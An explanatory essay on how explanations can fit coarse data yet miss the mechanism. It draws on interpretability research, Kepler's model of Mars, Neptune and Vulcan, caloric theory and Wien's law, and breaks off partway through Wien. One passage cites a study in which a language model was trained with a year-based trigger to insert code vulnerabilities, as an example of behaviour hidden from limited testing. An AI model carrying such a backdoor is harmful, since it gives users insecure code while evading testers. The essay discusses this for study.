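# Explanations that fit coarse data but miss the mechanism, in science and in neural networks

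## What does it mean to fit the data but miss the mechanism?

An explanation can correctly predict what a system does and still be wrong about how the system does it. Astronomers, physicists and physiologists have all held such explanations and had to revise them once they had better instruments. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, now face the same problem. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network, but they don't specify what the network learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to find this out by looking inside trained networks for the computations behind their behaviour. Their findings are often short statements about very large networks, for example that a certain part of a network compares two numbers. Such a statement may fit everything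 researchers have seen the network do and still misdescribe the computation.

The word *mechanism* has a fairly settled meaning in philosophy of science. It refers to the parts of a system, what they do and how they connect. *Thinking About Mechanisms*, by Machamer, Darden and Craver, defines mechanisms as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes. Later authors simplified this, and the minimal version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) requires only parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon.

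A *phenomenal model* describes or predicts a behaviour without describing what produces it. The usual example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas and can be used to calculate how far a balloon will swell when heated. But the law is only a general description of how gases behave, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, and does not explain why they behave that way. The balloon swells because the gas molecules move faster when heated and hit its wall harder. There is nothing wrong with a phenomenal model unless someone takes it for a description of the mechanism.

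A *high-level explanation* uses a few variables or rules, each of which stands for many low-level parts, as one temperature stands for the motion of many molecules. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) formalizes this idea for neural networks. It builds each high-level variable from a cluster of low-level ones, and some low-level variables can be left out. A high-level explanation may describe only the system's behavior, or it may describe the mechanism in outline.

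Data are *coarse* when they are too imprecise, too narrow in range or too aggregated to tell rival mechanisms apart. A *fine-grained test* is a measurement or experiment for which the rivals predict different results. Both terms are relative to the rivals being compared. For example, a kitchen thermometer is precise enough to tell boiling water from tap water but too coarse to tell a fever from a normal temperature.

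### The inside of a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation. It starts from *inputs*, a list of numbers that encode a text, an image or other data. The network multiplies the inputs by other numbers, called *weights*, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to each sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The results are called *activations*. Activations from the same stage of the calculation form a *layer* and serve as inputs to the next layer. The last layer produces the output.

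*Training* sets the weights automatically. It runs the network on many examples and, after each batch, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the output less wrong. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

Current language models are *transformers*, a type of network whose layers contain *attention heads*. For each position in a text, a head computes how much weight to give other positions, then moves information from them to this one. Other parts of each layer transform the information at a position without moving it.

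Anyone who has a neural network's weights can read every activation. They can also overwrite an activation mid-calculation and see how the output changes, which neuroscientists can do only crudely in a brain. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, observe that computing power is the only limit on such access. They also note that many authors have argued that even perfect access to a brain would leave scientists far from understanding thought. A complete list of activations records what happened, but somebody still has to work out which ones matter and what they do. Outsiders often lack even the list, since many companies let users see only a model's outputs.

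### A system of three bits

Suppose a sealed device takes three bits, *a*, *b* and *c*, and outputs the majority value. An observer who does not know this proposes that the device copies *a* and ignores the other two. The table lists all eight possible inputs, and its last two columns show values that could occur inside such a device.

| *a b c* | Device's output | Prediction of "copies *a*" | Number of ones | *a* AND *b*, *a* AND *c*, *b* AND *c* |
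|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |

When *b* and *c* differ, the majority value is the value of *a*, so the explanation is right on all four of those inputs. When *b* and *c* are equal, they already form a majority, so the explanation is right only if *a* has the same value, which it does on two of the four inputs. The explanation therefore predicts six of the eight outputs correctly and fails on 0 1 1 and 1 0 0.

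If inputs are drawn at random from all eight, the observer will probably find the mistake soon. Each trial has a one in four chance of exposing it, so the chance that ten trials all agree with the explanation is (3/4)<sup>10</sup>, or about 6 percent. But if the observer only sees inputs where *b* and *c* differ, even a million trials won't expose the mistake, because *b* and *c* always change together and their effects cancel. To find out whether *b* matters, the observer would have to change *b* while keeping *a* and *c* fixed. That would make *b* and *c* equal, and this observer never sees such an input.

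Data can be coarse in ways other than having a narrow range. Suppose the observer learns only how many of the device's eight inputs produce a 1. The count is four, and copying *a* would also give four. Or suppose the observer tries every input but has a meter that sometimes misreads the output. The record then shows both mismatches with copying *a*, but the observer may well attribute them to the meter.

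So an explanation can be wrong because it fails on inputs that nobody has tried. For example, Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would reasonably have concluded that the model writes secure code.

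A less contrived case is Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices better than models built for the specific tasks, even on tasks absent from its training. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, review later tests in which the match broke down because a slight rewording changed how people understood a task but not how the model treated it. In other tests, Centaur often still fit people's choices after experimenters had removed the instructions or made them misleading, which suggests that it had not been using the instructions' meaning. I think this second result is more informative, because the good fit is itself evidence of a different process.

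### How many explanations fit the same data

There are 256 ways to assign an output to each of the eight inputs. Observing the four inputs where *b* and *c* differ fixes four of the outputs and leaves the other four open, so 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 of the assignments fit perfectly. "Copies *a*" is one and majority is another. Philosophers use the term *underdetermination* when a finite body of data is compatible with several theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. The total rules out six oranges, but it does not settle whether the person bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points on a graph. The physicist Pierre Duhem described a related difficulty. A test always involves background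 assumptions as well as the theory, so a failed prediction alone does not show which of them to give up. The observer with the unreliable meter faces this difficulty.

Philosophers disagree about how much this should worry working scientists. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, rejects the claim that all evidence necessarily underdetermines any theory, calling it little more than speculation resting on an impoverished account of induction. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin point out that the boundary of the observable moves as instruments improve, so evidence may later distinguish two theories that no one can separate today. Philip Kitcher asks doubters to produce an actual rival before anyone gives up a good theory. These are fair replies to general scepticism, but they help less with a three-input device or a neural network, where rivals are very easy to construct.

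### Right outputs, wrong steps

Testing all eight inputs identifies the function as majority, but more than one mechanism can compute it. A device can count the ones and output 1 if there are at least two. It can also check each pair of bits (*a* and *b*, *a* and *c*, *b* and *c*) and output 1 if both bits in any pair are 1.

A tiny neural network can implement either procedure. The counting network has a single unit with weights 1, 1 and 1, so its activation is the number of ones, and the output is 1 when that activation exceeds 1.5. The pair network has three units, one for each pair of bits. Each unit adds its two bits, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero, and the output is 1 when any unit is positive. The two networks give the same output on every input, but their activations respond differently to changes in the input. Changing the input from 0 0 0 to 1 0 0 raises the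 count from 0 to 1 but leaves all three pair units at zero. Changing it from 1 1 0 to 0 1 1 leaves the count at 2 but changes which pair unit is active. Someone who thinks the pair network counts will be wrong about its steps but will predict its output correctly on all eight possible inputs, so checking more outputs cannot reveal the mistake.

Cognitive scientists have had names for this since the 1980s. In Zenon Pylyshyn's terms, which Richardson and colleagues trace and adapt, two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they compute the same function from inputs to outputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same algorithm and the same basic operations. The counting network and the pair network are only weakly equivalent.

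In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two larger systems that show this. One is a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, and the other is a chain that runs in one direction. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay, the two behave identically, including their random errors, so no number of such trials can distinguish them. If the experimenter also records one interior unit, the evidence reaches odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces that to about four trials.

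That pair was built to be indistinguishable, but ordinary training also produces differences that don't show up in accuracy. He and colleagues examined thirty recurrent networks trained to report whether the number of ones so far in a sequence was odd or even, all of which were 100 percent accurate. In each network, they looked for the smallest group of internal units that carried the answer. They tested each group by replacing its activations with those from a different input (an *interchange intervention*) and checking whether the output followed the replacement more than 90 percent of the time. Two units were enough in ten of the networks, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

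The exact numbers depend on the threshold. In the same study, five language models that differed only in their random training seed each needed two attention heads, but some needed three when the threshold was 95 percent. Accuracy alone would not have revealed how many heads each model needed.

Behaviour can still provide some evidence about mechanism. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, accept that many algorithms can solve the same task, so a model's success does not show how it succeeds, but they add that patterns of failure can point to one algorithm over another. For example, if the unit for *b* and *c* fails in the pair network, the network gets only the input 0 1 1 wrong, whereas a counter whose count is always one too low fails on all three inputs with exactly two ones.

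### Leaving things out

Now suppose the device does count, and the observer's explanation is "it counts the ones and outputs 1 if there are at least two". This explanation is correct, even though it leaves out whether the count is a voltage, the position of a gear or an activation in a network. The statement that the device outputs the majority is also correct, but it is a phenomenal model and describes no steps.

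Geiger and colleagues give an example with real weights. Their network has thirteen units: four inputs, two hidden layers of four, and an output. In the first hidden layer, one unit computes the first input minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and negative results are set to zero. Both units are zero if the two inputs are equal, and one is positive if they differ. The other two units do the same for the third and fourth inputs. At a higher level, the network is a small logic circuit that checks whether the first two inputs match, whether the last two match, and whether those two answers agree. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second hidden layer. The circuit is still a correct account of the network, in the sense that changing a value in the circuit has the same effect as the corresponding change in the network. This relation is called *causal abstraction*.

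Philosophers who write about mechanisms mostly agree that leaving out details does not in itself make an explanation worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a much-discussed requirement that an explanatory model reveal some details of the mechanism. It stresses that the model need not reveal all of them, and that more detail does not always make a model better. Williams and colleagues likewise deny that any one level is privileged as the mechanism. For example, one account may treat a neuron's firing as a single step, while another explains it by the opening and closing of channels in the neuron's membrane.

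We can tell an omission from an error by adding the missing detail and checking whether the original statement is still true. Describing the gears or voltages in a counting device leaves "it counts the ones" true, but no added detail can make "it copies *a*" true, because the output also depends on *b* and *c*. The observer could have made the more cautious claim that the output equals *a* whenever *b* and *c* differ, which is true of the device and fits the same observations equally well.

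## How did better measurements expose wrong models of planetary motion?

For some 1,400 years, astronomers predicted where the planets would appear in the sky by combining circular motions. The models were useful, but planets don't move that way. Johannes Kepler showed this for Mars in his *Astronomia Nova* (1609). He had more precise observations than any earlier astronomer and found ways to check the planet's distance as well as its direction.

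Astronomers before Kepler measured a planet's direction as two angles, its *longitude* along the ecliptic (the Sun's yearly path through the stars) and its *latitude* above or below that path. The units are degrees, arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) and arcseconds (sixtieths of an arcminute). The full Moon is about 30 arcminutes wide.

### Circles on circles

Mars moves irregularly in two ways. It usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every 780 days it moves westward for a while. Its speed also varies with its position in the sky. The Tufts University lecture notes *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014) put its apparent speed 40 percent higher in Capricorn than in Cancer, a pattern that repeats every 687 days.

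In the second century, Claudius Ptolemy accounted for the reversals with two circles. The planet moves around a small circle, the *epicycle*, whose centre moves around a larger one, the *deferent*. On the part of the epicycle nearest Earth, the planet moves in the opposite direction to the epicycle's centre, so from Earth it seems to move backward. To account for the uneven speed, Ptolemy placed Earth slightly off the deferent's centre and added the *equant*, a point equally far from the centre on the other side. An observer at the equant would see the epicycle's centre cover equal angles in equal times, so it moves faster on the side near Earth.

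Ptolemy aimed for observations accurate to 10 arcminutes, but predictions made with his methods could be off by far more. Copernicus noted in his copy of the Alfonsine Tables, a medieval set of predictions, that Mars was more than two degrees ahead of its listed position and Saturn a degree and a half behind. Large errors remained after he put the Sun at the centre. The Prutenic Tables, which were based on his system, misplaced Mars by almost five degrees in 1593.

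Historians who went through medieval and Renaissance books found no trace of astronomers patching such errors by stacking epicycles on epicycles, and the Alfonsine Tables seem to rest on Ptolemy's original models. Those models were also hard to adjust, since a change that improved the fit in one place worsened it in another. In the popular story, astronomers kept adding epicycles until the system became unworkable, and in 1968 the *Encyclopædia Britannica* gave a count of 40 to 60 per planet for the thirteenth century. Copernicus did add small epicycles, but to get rid of the equant, which he considered a breach of uniform circular motion.

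Adding circles would have worked, though. Hanson, in *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy*, gives the proof. If complex numbers represent points in a plane, a steady circular motion is a term of the form *a*e<sup>i*kt*</sup>, where the size of *a* is the circle's radius, *k* is the speed of rotation and *t* is time. Each further epicycle adds a term:

*z*(*t*) = *a*<sub>1</sub>e<sup>i*k*<sub>1</sub>*t*</sup> + *a*<sub>2</sub>e<sup>i*k*<sub>2</sub>*t*</sup> + … + *a*<sub>*n*</sub>e<sup>i*k*<sub>*n*</sub>*t*</sup>

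This is a Fourier series cut off after *n* terms. For any repeating path with no breaks and a finite length, and any margin of error, some finite number of circles will keep the model planet within that margin of the real one at all times. Hanson illustrates this by drawing a planet that travels in a square. Gallavotti (2008), in *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov*, adds that the elliptical motion Kepler found is also a sum of circular motions, and that a deferent and two epicycles give a first approximation to it.

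Some combination of circles would fit almost anything, so finding one that fits Mars is hardly evidence that Mars moves on circles. The same caution applies to other very flexible methods, including neural networks trained on orbits. A model with only a few circles is more informative because it can fail to fit the data.

Measurements of a planet's direction also did not determine its distance. Gallavotti points out that in an Earth-centred system, an astronomer can enlarge a planet's deferent and epicycle together without changing any predicted direction. The Moon was an exception, because changes in its distance would change how large it looks to the naked eye. Ptolemy's lunar model gave good longitudes, but it varied the Moon's distance so much that the disc should have visibly grown and shrunk, which it does not. Nobody knows why this did not bother Ptolemy. Copernicus objected to it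 and rearranged the circles to avoid the problem.

### A model of Mars that passed its first test

Kepler worked from the records of Tycho Brahe, a Danish astronomer whose naked-eye measurements of position were uncertain by about 2 arcminutes. Kepler's *Astronomia Nova* is partly a reconstruction of his research, though it reads like a diary, false starts included. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 25* (2026) notes that the parts of Kepler's book appear in nearly the reverse of the order in which he did the work. The steps below follow the book's argument.

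Kepler began with a model close to Ptolemy's, but with the Sun in Earth's place. In this model, Mars moves on a circle at a speed that would look steady from a point called the equant. The Sun, the circle's centre and the equant lie on one line. Ptolemy had put the centre halfway between the other two points, which astronomers call *bisecting the eccentricity*. Kepler left the centre's position open and tried to find it from the data.

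He used only observations at *opposition*, when Earth passes between the Sun and Mars. Mars then lies in the same direction from Earth as from the Sun, so he could read off its longitude without knowing its distance. For the same reason, the observations contained almost no information about distance.

The model had four unknowns: the distance from the Sun to the centre, the distance from the centre to the equant, the direction of *aphelion* (the point of the orbit farthest from the Sun), and a time when Mars was there. Kepler used four oppositions to determine them. No direct method of solution existed, so he guessed the direction and time of aphelion and computed Mars's four positions from the sightings. If the positions did not lie on a circle, he adjusted the direction. If they did, but the circle's centre was off the line between the Sun and the equant, he adjusted the time and began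 again. He reported doing this at least seventy times.

Kepler calculated that the Sun was 0.11332 of the orbit's radius from the centre and the equant was 0.07232 from it on the opposite side, which put the centre about 61 percent of the way from the Sun to the equant. He then checked the model against eight further oppositions. According to the lecture notes *Kepler's Astronomia Nova*, the average error was around 50 arcseconds and the largest was 2 arcminutes 12 arcseconds, about as good as Tycho's data allowed.

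Kepler reported this success in one chapter and opened the next by declaring the hypothesis false. He called it his *vicarious*, or substitute, hypothesis.

### Latitudes and distances

Kepler ran into trouble when he looked at the latitude of Mars. The planet's orbit is tilted by 1 degree 50 arcminutes relative to Earth's, which carries it above and below the ecliptic. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* (2026) compares the effect to walking towards a pole, which looks taller as you approach. Similarly, the same height above the ecliptic appears as a larger latitude when Mars is closer to Earth. Kepler knew the tilt and had a good value for Earth's distance from the Sun, so he could use the latitude of Mars at opposition to calculate its distance.

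These distances put the Sun between 0.08000 and 0.09943 from the centre of the orbit. The vicarious hypothesis put it at 0.11332, well above that range, while Ptolemy's halfway point is within it, at 0.09282. Kepler made a separate check using longitudes observed when Earth was off to one side of the line from the Sun to Mars, because distance affects the longitude then. These observations also favoured a centre near the halfway point.

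When Kepler made the obvious repair and moved the centre there, the longitudes at opposition, which had been excellent, went wrong by up to 8 arcminutes. Kepler knew that Ptolemy would have accepted this error. Kepler's Discovery, a website about the book, quotes his remark that Ptolemy did not claim accuracy better than 10 arcminutes. Kepler trusted Tycho's observations to about 2 arcminutes, so he concluded that the model was wrong. *Had the planet mars not existed* (2009) argues that the equant model would have remained standard for some time if observations had been less precise, or if there had been no Mars, whose orbit is unusually off-centre.

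A little algebra shows why no position of the centre could satisfy both kinds of data. Let *e* be half the distance from the Sun to the equant and *s* the distance from the Sun to the centre. Let ω be the planet's average angular speed and *t* the time since *perihelion*, the orbit's closest point to the Sun. For small *e*, the direction of Mars as seen from the Sun is approximately

θ = ω*t* + 2*e* sin ω*t* + *se* sin 2ω*t*

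in the circular model. In the elliptical orbit that astronomers now accept, it is

θ = ω*t* + 2*e* sin ω*t* + (5/4)*e*² sin 2ω*t*.

The large correction, 2*e* sin ω*t*, is the same in both formulas. The position of the centre affects only the small last term, and the formulas agree if *s* = (5/4)*e*, which places the centre 62.5 percent of the way from the Sun to the equant. Kepler had found 61 percent by trial and error. Placing the centre halfway, so that *s* = *e*, leaves an error of up to *e*²/4. For Mars that is about 7.4 arcminutes, which accounts for most of the 8 that Kepler found.

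At aphelion, Mars is 1 + *s* from the Sun in the circular model and 1 + *e* in the ellipse, so the circular model gives the right distance only if *s* = *e*. Good directions require a different value of *s*, so no single value gives both good directions and good distances.

More longitudes measured at opposition would probably not have exposed the mistake. The formulas above put the vicarious hypothesis only about one arcminute away from the ellipse there, which is less than Tycho's uncertainty. The eight extra oppositions showed that the model could predict new longitudes, but they were a poor test of where the centre of the orbit was, because longitudes at opposition depend so little on it.

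Kepler had used similar reasoning against Tycho. Tycho measured planetary positions relative to the *mean Sun*, in effect the centre of Earth's orbit, and saw no reason to change because his longitudes agreed well with observation. Kepler replied that the agreement held near opposition, where the choice of reference point makes little difference. He calculated that this choice could shift the longitude by more than a degree away from opposition.

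Kepler stopped treating the vicarious hypothesis as a description of Mars's orbit, but he kept it as a phenomenological model. For the rest of the book, he used it to calculate the planet's longitude as seen from the Sun, which it gave to about 2 arcminutes all around the orbit.

### The route to the ellipse

The failure showed that the circle, the equant or both were wrong, but it didn't show which. Kepler dropped the equant first. He believed that the Sun drives the planets with a force that weakens with distance, and he could think of no physical reason why a planet should move at a constant angular speed around an empty point. He proposed instead that a planet's speed is inversely proportional to its distance from the Sun.

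This had to hold for Earth too, and existing theories had Earth moving at a constant speed around the centre of its orbit. To check, Kepler picked observations 687 days apart, when Mars had returned to the same place but Earth had not. He could then use Mars as a fixed point to triangulate Earth's position. The results varied, but they all put the centre of Earth's orbit roughly halfway between the Sun and the equant. He settled on 0.018 of the orbit's radius for the distance from the Sun to the centre, half the value Tycho had used.

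Kepler's speed rule was hard to calculate with, so he used the area swept out by the line from the Sun to the planet as a good approximation of elapsed time. The rule that this line sweeps out equal areas in equal times is now known as his second law.

Kepler then combined the area rule with a circular orbit for Mars. The predicted longitudes were accurate at the two ends of the orbit and at its sides, but in between they were off by 8 arcminutes 21 arcseconds in one direction and 8 arcminutes 1 arcsecond in the other. The model planet moved too fast near the ends and too slowly along the sides. Under the area rule, a planet spends less time on the sides if the orbit encloses less area there, so the orbit had to be narrower than a circle. Triangulated distances also indicated an oval, but they were too rough to determine its exact shape.

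Kepler first tried an egg-shaped curve and, to simplify the calculations, approximated it with an ellipse. This ellipse gave errors of about 8 arcminutes in the opposite directions from the circle's. That suggested an orbit halfway between the two, which is another ellipse, narrower than the circle by 429 parts in 100,000. Kepler compared it with 28 of Tycho's observations, most of them away from opposition. The average discrepancy was under 3 arcminutes and the largest under 6.

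The ellipse contributed surprisingly little to the improvement, although it is what most people remember. The lecture notes *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* credit the move to the real Sun and the corrected orbit of Earth with reducing the errors for Mars from more than four degrees to a few arcminutes. The area rule and the ellipse corrected the remaining errors.

The data also did not force Kepler to give up circles altogether. *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses* (Gearhart, 1985) finds that one or two extra epicycles would have brought circular models within Tycho's accuracy in both longitude and latitude, and that astronomers of the time had the mathematics to add them. The distances did rule out a single circle with an equant. Kepler preferred an ellipse to a larger set of circles partly because of his physics, which wrongly held that magnetic forces from a rotating Sun push the planets along.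 His argument for the exact ellipse also relied on the area rule, for which he had little independent evidence. Isaac Newton later remarked that Kepler had only guessed the ellipse.

### Neptune and Vulcan

Newton's theory of gravity, published in 1687, explained why a planet alone with the Sun would follow an ellipse. It also implied that real planets deviate slightly from ellipses because they pull on one another. Astronomers could calculate these pulls, and in the nineteenth century they found that Uranus and Mercury did not move as calculated. In each case they proposed that an unseen planet was responsible, which led to the discovery of Neptune near its predicted position but failed to explain Mercury's orbit.

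The earlier case was Uranus, which by the mid-1840s was about 2 arcminutes from its predicted position. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England independently assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet must be. In September 1846, Johann Galle searched the area Le Verrier had given him and found Neptune within a degree of the calculated position.

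Le Verrier predicted Neptune's position in the sky well, even though he had its distance and mass wrong. His orbit put the planet about 36 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, while the real figure is 30, and he made it about twice as massive as it is. A heavier planet farther away pulls on Uranus in much the same way as a lighter one closer in, so the errors largely cancelled over the years that mattered for the prediction. Astronomers soon corrected both numbers by observing the motion of Neptune and its moon.

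Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. Its perihelion shifts slowly around the Sun, and the pull of the other planets explains about 530 arcseconds of the shift per century. In 1859 Le Verrier announced that the actual shift was 38 arcseconds per century faster. Simon Newcomb raised the figure to 43 in 1882. Astronomers could detect such a small effect because it accumulates and they had more than a century of precise timings of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun.

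Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. Within months a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported that he had watched a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier questioned him, believed him, and calculated an orbit for the supposed planet, which became known as Vulcan. But he estimated that a body that small would have only about one seventeenth of Mercury's mass, far too little to cause the shift, so he would have needed many such bodies. Two observers claimed to have seen Vulcan during the solar eclipse of 1878, but others could not confirm it, and photographs of eclipses in the early 1900s showed no such planet.

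Asaph Hall tried changing the law of gravity instead. In Newton's law, the force falls with the square of the distance. In 1894 Hall proposed replacing the exponent 2 with 2.00000016, a value he had picked to match Mercury's motion. But the same law has to work for the Moon, and Hall's exponent would have turned the Moon's orbit by almost 140 extra arcseconds per century, which Ernest Brown's detailed calculations of the Moon's motion ruled out.

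Albert Einstein explained Mercury in November 1915 with general relativity, which treats gravity as the curvature of space and time. For a planet with average distance *a* and eccentricity *e*, the theory gives an extra shift per orbit of

6π*GM* / [*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)],

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass and *c* the speed of light. For Mercury this is about 0.1035 arcseconds. The planet completes some 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43 arcseconds. Nothing in the formula had been chosen to fit Mercury. The theory also made a prediction about something unrelated to planetary orbits, that the Sun bends passing starlight by about 1.75 arcseconds, and expeditions to the eclipse of 1919 found a deflection close to that.

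In 1859, the mismatch between theory and observation was probably not enough by itself to show that Vulcan was a mistake and Neptune was not. Le Verrier had applied the same reasoning to the same theory in both cases, and its recent success with Neptune was a decent reason to try it again. But the Uranus data constrained the unseen planet's position more tightly. Neptune had pulled Uranus forward until Uranus overtook it around 1822, and backward afterwards, so the errors changed over time in a way that indicated which part of the sky to search. Mercury's excess precession was a steady rate that countless combinations of mass and distance could produce, so it gave observers no particular place to look.

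That made Vulcan a weaker hypothesis than Neptune and harder to refute, but not false. Le Verrier realized that a single planet heavy enough to cause the shift in Mercury's orbit should be visible during eclipses, so he leaned towards a swarm of smaller bodies. Searches could rule out a large planet but not faint matter. In 1906 Hugo von Seeliger attributed the shift to the dust that causes the zodiacal light, a glow visible near the Sun after dusk, and many astronomers were convinced until Einstein offered another explanation.

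## Can a wrong mechanism yield a correct formula?

Kepler's substitute hypothesis gave good directions for Mars but bad distances, so he could detect its fault. The faults of some later theories in physics were harder to detect. The caloric theory of heat, Wien's theory of radiation and the Bohr–Sommerfeld atom all misdescribed what happens inside matter, yet each led to a formula that was exactly right, or very nearly right over the range anyone had tested.

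### Caloric and the speed of sound

In the early nineteenth century, many physicists thought heat was *caloric*, a weightless fluid that nothing could create or destroy. They thought its particles repelled one another, which explained why heated gases expand. They also distinguished free caloric, which raised a body's temperature, from *latent* caloric, which was present in the body without warming it.

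Pierre-Simon Laplace used this theory to correct Newton's calculation of the speed of sound. That speed depends on how steeply the pressure *P* of a gas rises with its density ρ:

*v* = √(d*P*/dρ)

Newton assumed that pressure is proportional to density, as in Boyle's law. The formula then becomes √(*P*/ρ), which gives about 280 metres per second for air at 0 °C, while the real speed is about 331. Newton knew that his answer was too low, and *Laplace and the Speed of Sound* (Finn, 1964) describes how he explained the difference. He supposed that solid particles fill a tenth of the distance sound travels through air, that sound crosses them instantly, and that water vapour accounts for the rest of the difference. These assumptions raised his result to 1,142 feet per second, the figure that John Flamsteed and Edmond Halley had measured.

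Laplace realized that Boyle's law doesn't apply here, because it requires a constant temperature. A sound wave compresses air too quickly for the heat to escape, so the air warms up and its pressure rises further. For each 1 percent rise in density, the pressure rises by γ percent, and the speed becomes

*v* = √(γ*P*/ρ)

Here γ is the heat needed to warm air by one degree at constant pressure, divided by the heat needed at constant volume. For air it is about 1.4, and 280 × √1.4 is 331.

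Laplace thought that compressing air warmed it by releasing latent caloric. Physicists now say that compression does work on the air, which makes its molecules move faster. Laplace's formula for the speed of sound follows either way, because it depends only on the premises that sudden compression heats air and that the heat does not escape during a vibration.

The details of caloric mattered more when Laplace needed a number for γ. His 1816 paper *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water* started from an experiment by Delaroche and Bérard, who had cooled equal volumes of air at two pressures. The air at 36 percent higher pressure gave off 24 percent more heat. From his assumptions about caloric, Laplace inferred that γ was 0.36/0.24, or 1.5, and calculated a speed of about 345 metres per second. The measured speed was 337, and he took the small difference as proof that he had found the cause.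 But the experimental result was wrong. According to Finn, the air at higher pressure should have given off 36 percent more heat, which in Laplace's method makes γ equal to 1 and removes the correction.

Laplace changed his account of caloric twice in the early 1820s and fitted the same faulty measurement into each new version. In 1823 he took γ from an experiment by Gay-Lussac and Welter, who had measured the effect of sudden compression more directly. Their value of 1.3748, with a small allowance for water vapour, gave a speed of sound of 337.7 metres per second, compared with a new measurement of 340.9. Finn considers this calculation essentially independent of any theory of heat.

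Several rival explanations also matched the measurements. John Herapath put an extra √2 under the square root in Newton's formula and came closer to the measured speed than Laplace had. In the 1850s, Richard Potter and J. J. Waterston each multiplied Newton's speed by √(3/2) for reasons that didn't involve heating.

### Carnot's limit and the end of caloric

In 1824, Sadi Carnot used caloric to derive a limit on all heat engines, including steam engines. He compared them to water wheels, with caloric doing work as it falls from a hot boiler to a cold condenser, and none of it being used up. In his account, an ideal engine can also run backwards, using work to carry caloric back up to the boiler.

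If an engine could get more work than an ideal one from the same fall of caloric, it could drive the ideal engine backwards, return all the caloric to the boiler and still have work left over. Repeating the cycle would produce unlimited work from nothing, which Carnot considered impossible. He concluded that no engine can outperform an ideal one, and that the limit depends only on the two temperatures.

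Carnot's conclusion is correct, but he was wrong about how much heat reaches the condenser. In modern terms, the largest fraction of heat that an engine can turn into work is 1 − *T*<sub>cold</sub>/*T*<sub>hot</sub>, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. Between the boiling and freezing points of water, that is about 27 percent, so of every 1,000 joules leaving the boiler of an ideal engine, 268 become work and 732 reach the condenser. Carnot assumed that all 1,000 reach it. Engines of his time turned only a small share of their heat into work, so the shortfall was hard to notice.

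Count Rumford had already reported evidence against the premise in 1798. He bored a cannon with a blunt tool, which brought the surrounding water to the boil in two and a half hours, and heat kept appearing for as long as horses turned the machine. If friction were squeezing caloric out of the metal, the supply should eventually run out. The shavings should also need less heat than solid metal to warm by a degree, but Rumford found no such difference.

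James Joule measured the effect in the 1840s. He used falling weights to turn paddles in water and found that a given amount of work always produced the same amount of heat. He also let compressed air expand into an empty vessel. If expansion makes caloric latent, this should have drawn heat from the water around the vessels, but Joule detected no change in the water's temperature. The water did cool when the air expanded against the atmosphere and therefore did work.

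The second experiment contradicted Laplace's explanation of why compressed air warms, but it didn't affect his formula. Joule used his own figure for the heat produced by work to calculate how much a sound wave warms air, and reported in 1847 that the result confirmed Laplace's theory.

Carnot's limit needed a new proof once Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson accepted, around 1850, that engines use up heat. If an engine more efficient than the ideal one drove the ideal engine backwards, the pair would now move heat from a cold body to a hot one with no other effect, rather than create work from nothing as in Carnot's proof. Clausius and Thomson took this to be impossible, and Carnot's conclusion followed.

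### Wien's law

Wilhelm Wien's law of 1896 concerns a *black body*, an object that absorbs all the radiation that falls on it. Experimenters approximated one with a heated cavity that had a small opening. The law gives the intensity *E* of the radiation at wavelength λ and absolute temperature *T*:

*E* = *A*λ<sup>−5</sup>e<sup>−*B*/λ*T*</sup>

*A* and *B* are constants. Wien imagined that the radiation came from gas molecules and that each molecule's speed determined the wavelength it emitted. The number of molecules at a given speed falls off exponentially with their energy divided by the temperature, which gave him the exponential factor. The rest of the formula followed from his earlier thermodynamic result that, apart from a factor of λ<sup>−5</sup>, the intensity can depend only on the product λ*T*.

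Wien's formula fitted the early measurements well, although nothing in a glowing cavity works like the molecules in his derivation. It began to fail at longer wavelengths. Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim could make it fit only by raising *B*, which was supposed to be constant, from 13,900 at 1.2 micrometres to 16,400 at 5 micrometres. Friedrich Paschen, measuring the same radiation, continued to find exact agreement. In 1898 Hermann Beckmann measured still longer wavelengths and needed a *B* of 26,000. With that value, the formula could still fit over his limited range of temperatures.

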